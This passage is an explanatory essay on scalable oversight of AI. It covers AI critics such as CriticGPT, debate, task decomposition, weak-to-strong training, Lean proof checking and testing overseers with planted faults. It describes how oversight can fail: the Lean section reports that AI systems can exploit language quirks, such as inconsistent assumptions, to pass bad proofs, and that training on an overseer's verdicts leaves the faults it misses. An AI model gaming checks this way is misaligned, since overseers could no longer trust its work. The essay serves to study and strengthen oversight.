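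Most of the remaining errors were answers the group felt sure about. The combined MMLU answers reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions, but only 81% of those were right, so 16 of the 22 errors were made with near certainty. On QuALITY, 88% of the 89 surest answers were right, and the rest made up 11 of the 14 errors. A company that sent only the doubtful answers for a second check would have missed most of the mistakes.

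Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each group for scoring too high without the model. The two scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, so they already had the knowledge or skill that the assistant was meant to supply. The researchers acknowledge that these exclusions make it harder to observe cases where the assistant fails to help. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which would be impossible on a task that even experts can't solve.

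Cross-examination may explain less of the gains than it appears to. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that, on MMLU, participants who had more than one exchange with the assistant were less likely to be right. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations. But Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the improvement came from participants answering for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's.

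Suppose a person knows 30 out of 100 answers for certain, and the model gets 60% of the other 70 right. Together they get 30 + 42 = 72 right, even though the person hasn't caught any errors in the model's reasoning. Once the model also gets those 30 right, the two together do no better than the model alone.

### AI critics

A critic is a model that reads a question and an answer and comments on the answer's faults. Checking a reported fault is often easier than finding it. In one example, a user asked for a function that opened files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with that name. The critic commented that a file in a folder with a similar name could pass the check. A programmer can confirm this in a minute.

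*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and wrote an explanation of each bug. They then rated several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these ratings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to score well on it. Because the contractors had planted the bugs themselves, they could recognise a critique that missed one, even if they would never have found it in someone else's code. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automatic tests.

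CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more planted bugs than the human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. For naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. McAleese and colleagues attributed the reviewers' lower detection rate mainly to their short reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, such as of particular Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

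They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a person rechecked the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that a problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters working without critiques marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree.

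The two percentages can't be compared directly, because the 24% applies only to answers the critic had flagged. If the critic flagged a quarter of all answers, the confirmed problems were 6% of the total, no more than second raters found unaided, though reviewers would have had far fewer answers to read. Some reviewers may also have agreed with a critique because it sounded convincing.

Critics invent bugs much more often than people do. Contractors who edited the critic's comments produced fewer invented bugs than the critic alone and more thorough reviews than contractors working by themselves. The critic's own balance is adjustable. It drafts a number of critiques and keeps the one with the highest value of

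reward model's score + λ × (number of passages criticised).

Raising λ produces longer critiques, which report more real bugs but also more false ones. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would give the best training data, and they warn that critics may introduce consistent biases of their own. If all the raters in a company use the same critic, they share its mistakes.

A critic can also narrow what its reader looks for. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) uses a small study of AI-assisted reviewing to suggest that a detailed critique covers a lot of evidence but influences which issues human supervisors notice. A reviewer who has worked through ten comments may feel finished and look less carefully for an eleventh fault that the critic missed than they would have without its help.

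Recchia and colleagues found a related problem when people checked a model's claims online. Participants read long answers by GPT-4, and half also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to research them. The guidance gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the answers after doing the research, even when they were wrong.

### Debate

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Training rewards each copy for winning. Irving and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2018, hoped that a false claim would be easier to expose than to defend. If so, the judge would only have to follow the exchange on the disputed point, not master the whole subject. But the same reward pushes one copy to make the best possible case for a wrong answer, so debate works only if the copy defending the truth is consistently more persuasive.

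Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and is assigned the wrong one half the time. According to Recchia and colleagues, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that judges agreed with stronger consultants more often and became less accurate as a result. In debate, by contrast, McAleese and colleagues cite the same experiment as showing that judges on QuALITY were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. The debaters had read the stories and the judges hadn't, but lacking a text is a much smaller handicap than being unable to follow the argument.

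Debate did less well in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), in which raters judged whether sentences were factually accurate. The analysis covered sentences on which the assisting model was unsure of its verdict. When the model's verdict was right, most kinds of assistance made raters significantly more accurate than they were alone, but reading a debate did not (p = 0.49). Debates also did no harm when the model was wrong, so raters may have ignored them.

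The same study found that some of the more helpful aids also misled people. Raters tended to rely too much on the model's verdict when they saw it with the model's evidence and reasoning, or with a statement of its confidence.

Recchia and colleagues tested a simpler method related to debate with 192 people. The participants discussed difficult questions with GPT-4, which they knew was right most of the time (the actual figure was 75%). Half of them first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when GPT-4's own answer was wrong, but gave no advantage overall. When a model is right 75% of the time, a loss of only 5 points on its right answers cancels a gain of 15 points on its wrong ones. The method may still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer, such as an unsafe dose, does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

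Neither debate nor a critic can draw attention to an error that the models don't detect. Two copies of the same model are likely to miss the same errors. If both miss a security hole, the debate won't bring it to the judge's attention.

### Breaking the work into parts

Someone who can't judge a long report may still be able to check whether a quotation supports the sentence that cites it. Task decomposition extends this idea by dividing the work until each part is small enough for a person to check, then combining the results.

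In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini split questions into subtasks, answer each one and state its confidence. People recruited online answered the subtasks where its confidence was below 0.8 and could overrule its answers to the others. The model then combined the subtask answers into a final answer. The researchers used this method only on the 191 questions the model was least sure about.

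People's accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on QuALITY, by 18 on a set of very hard academic questions called Humanity's Last Exam, and by 10 on factual questions that require a search. These gains are uncertain because the 191 questions included only about 30 from QuALITY and 15 from Humanity's Last Exam.

On three tests of whether people could detect deception, the gain was zero. Xu and colleagues think the model broke down the topic of each conversation instead of the question of whether one of the speakers was being deceptive. Other faults may be equally hard to find when work is checked in pieces. For example, one function in a program may assume that its input is safe, while another passes it whatever the user typed. Two reviewers who each see only one function can both approve it and miss the security flaw.

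The study also measured how much people could add to a model that is more accurate than they are. On 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 49.9% for a majority vote of people working unaided. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so always choosing correctly between them would have raised accuracy to 77.8%. Choosing by their stated confidence raised it only to 69.3%. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was little help in deciding when to ask a person.

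Another aid showed people the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On the hard questions, it raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose 17.4 points where the model was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain wasn't statistically significant. People had mostly learned to accept good suggestions rather than to reject bad ones, which is an overseer's job.

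These results are consistent with a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Recchia and colleagues cite. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the people, adding human input typically lowered performance.

### Training a strong model on weak labels

The aids described so far are meant to improve human judgement. Weak-to-strong training instead uses the imperfect judgements as labels, in the hope that a strong model will learn something better from them. The model may already have learned in its early training what makes a proof valid. If so, imperfect labels may be enough to teach it that the trainer wants valid proofs.

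Burns and colleagues (2024) tested this by using a weaker model in place of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned strong models on the weak model's labels, and the strong models usually became more accurate than their supervisor, though less accurate than they would have been with correct labels. A useful measure is the share of the gap that the strong model recovers:

(strong model trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak supervisor).

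Suppose a supervisor labels 60% of examples correctly. If a strong model reaches 78% accuracy when trained on those labels and 90% when trained on correct ones, it has recovered 18 of the 30 percentage points between the supervisor's accuracy and its own best result, or 60% of the gap.

How much a strong model can recover from a supervisor's flawed labels depends on the kind of mistake the supervisor makes. If the supervisor labels 900 of 1,000 pairs correctly and prefers a polished wrong answer in the other 100, a model that always picks the right answer matches 900 labels, while one that predicts the supervisor's choice matches all 1,000. Training therefore favours imitating the supervisor, if the model can learn to do so. If the 100 mistakes were random, there would be no pattern to imitate. The strong model could memorise them, but that wouldn't help it predict the labels on new pairs.

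*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes modelling what the supervisor knows. Trainers could use this approach to discount the 100 bad labels, but only if they can estimate the limits of the supervisor's knowledge.

A weak supervisor may be able to contribute more through comments than through labels. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weaker model criticised a stronger model's answers, and the stronger model revised them. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the weaker model solved 40% at the first attempt and the stronger one 71.7%. The critiques still improved the stronger model's results, though poor critiques helped less than good ones.

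The stronger model can test a comment against the problem and ignore the comment if it is wrong, but a single label gives the model nothing to examine. Being able to test comments probably protects the stronger model from many of its critic's mistakes, but it doesn't help with a fault that neither model can recognise. The researchers could measure the improvement on AIME only because the problems have known answers.

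### Checks that need no rater

A program can check some kinds of work. Lean is a language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to verify. Its kernel, a small central program, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results. Clear prose and a confident tone don't affect the check, so rewarding a model for accepted proofs doesn't encourage it to sound persuasive.

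In October 2026, the company Axiom put one of the longest proofs in mathematics through Lean, a program that checks proofs. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry and proves that the list is complete. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in Lean in 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines.

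The work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were misprints, mistakes in tables or missing conditions, but 34 were noteworthy departures from the published record that Axiom had to resolve. The most serious error concerned the unbalanced group theorem, which mathematicians use to show that nothing is missing from the list. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains that Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion on which the theorem's 1986 proof depends. The theorem is still true, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it a different way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

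The flawed argument had stood in the literature for 40 years. A rater who knew only that the conclusion was right would have approved it, and it would also have earned a reward based on final answers.

Lean's kernel verifies that a proof establishes the statement written above it, but somebody still has to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians think it means. Jason Rute warned on a forum for Lean users that AI systems can exploit quirks of the language to make a bad proof look believable, for example by placing inconsistent assumptions before a theorem (Rute, 2025). Anything follows from a contradiction, so the kernel will accept the proof even though it proves nothing of interest. Reading a statement and its definitions is much less work than reading 15,000 pages, but it requires somebody who knows the subject.

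The kernel can also be wrong. In 2026, Anthropic's models produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in about eleven days. It used only Lean's three standard axioms and left no step unproved, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. The security company Trail of Bits then got the checker to accept a short, bogus proof of the same theorem. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces this to a bug that affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. Deliberately bad proofs test a proof checker the way control pairs test a rater.

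Computers can also check some attacks on software and codes by running them. HAWK is a method for producing digital signatures that are meant to stay secure against quantum computers. Its designers, who include researchers at Leiden University (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026), entered it in a contest to choose new US standards, where it survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, then found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher wasn't a specialist in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

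HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Specialists had proved that a certain kind of extra symmetry would allow an attack if someone could find it efficiently, but they hadn't settled whether HAWK's lattice had a symmetry that an attacker could find this way. The model found one, which reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover the secret key at HAWK's smallest key size from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to break, and nobody was yet using HAWK to protect real data.

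These reviewers missed the fault even though, unlike Swedish Radio's listeners, they had a description of it. The model, which worked as several agents, nearly missed it too. The first agent to consider the idea rejected it as infeasible before a second made it work.

Anthropic could confirm the HAWK attack by running it, but another of the model's discoveries was much harder to verify. The model improved an attack on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, that had been weakened from ten rounds of scrambling to seven. Nobody can run this attack, because it would require obtaining 2¹⁰⁵ encrypted messages. The model found it in a week, but two researchers, who weren't cryptographers, then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct.

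Running an attack can prove that a weakness exists, but a failed search doesn't prove that there is none. Two years of review without a successful attack on HAWK therefore didn't prove it secure. A novel or career advice can't be run or checked by a proof kernel, so the remaining option is to test the overseer.

### What planted faults can show

To address a null result, ITU-R recommends adding anchors that experts can hear and inexpert listeners can't. A company can similarly test any overseer, whether a person, a critic or a team of both, by planting faults in some of the outputs the overseer reviews. An overseer that finds all 60 planted faults of one kind very probably catches at least 95% of such faults, since one that caught only 95% would find all 60 less than 5% of the time.

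Such a test changes what a clean report is worth. Suppose that a program has a 10% chance of containing a known kind of security hole and, independently, a 10% chance of containing a kind that nobody has described. The overseer catches 90% of the first kind and none of the second. If it reports no problem, the chance of a known kind of hole falls to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 1.1%,

while the chance of an undescribed kind stays at 10%. Without the planted faults, the company wouldn't know the 90% figure, so it couldn't say how much reassurance the report gave even about familiar holes.

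McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their planted bugs were quite different from natural ones: more severe on average and harder for people to catch. But a rater had already caught the natural bugs, so neither collection contained any that everyone had missed. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to plant more realistic bugs. They also asked contractors to check that a critic missed each planted bug in at least one of three attempts, which steers the collection towards bugs the critic tends to miss. Both approaches still require a person or model to think of each bug before planting it.

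Comparing two reviewers' findings gives a rough estimate of how many faults both have missed. If one finds 30 faults, the other finds 20, and 12 of these are the same, then the second reviewer found 12/30, or 40%, of the faults known from the first. If that rate holds for all faults, there are about 50 in total. Together the two have found 38, so about 12 remain. The calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. Reviewers with the same habits will overlap more, which makes the estimate too low, and the estimate excludes any faults that neither reviewer could see.

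The best material for a harder test may be real errors that specialists once overlooked. A company could give an overseer the original HAWK design, or the 1986 proof, and see whether it finds the problem. If a model's training data includes reports of the discovery, it may just repeat the answer, so the test needs an overseer that hasn't seen those reports. Even then, the test would only cover errors that somebody later found, which may be easier to detect than those still undiscovered.

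Audio engineers can accept errors that experts miss more easily than other developers can. If a wide range of capable listeners try to hear a difference between a codec's output and the original and can't, the codec has done its job, even if instruments detect one. But a program with a security hole that no reviewer can find is still insecure, and an attacker with a better model may soon find it.

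The codec in a listening test also stays the same no matter who listens, but training a generative model on an overseer's verdicts removes the faults the overseer catches and leaves the ones it misses. The company therefore has to test the overseer again, with new planted faults, after each round of training.
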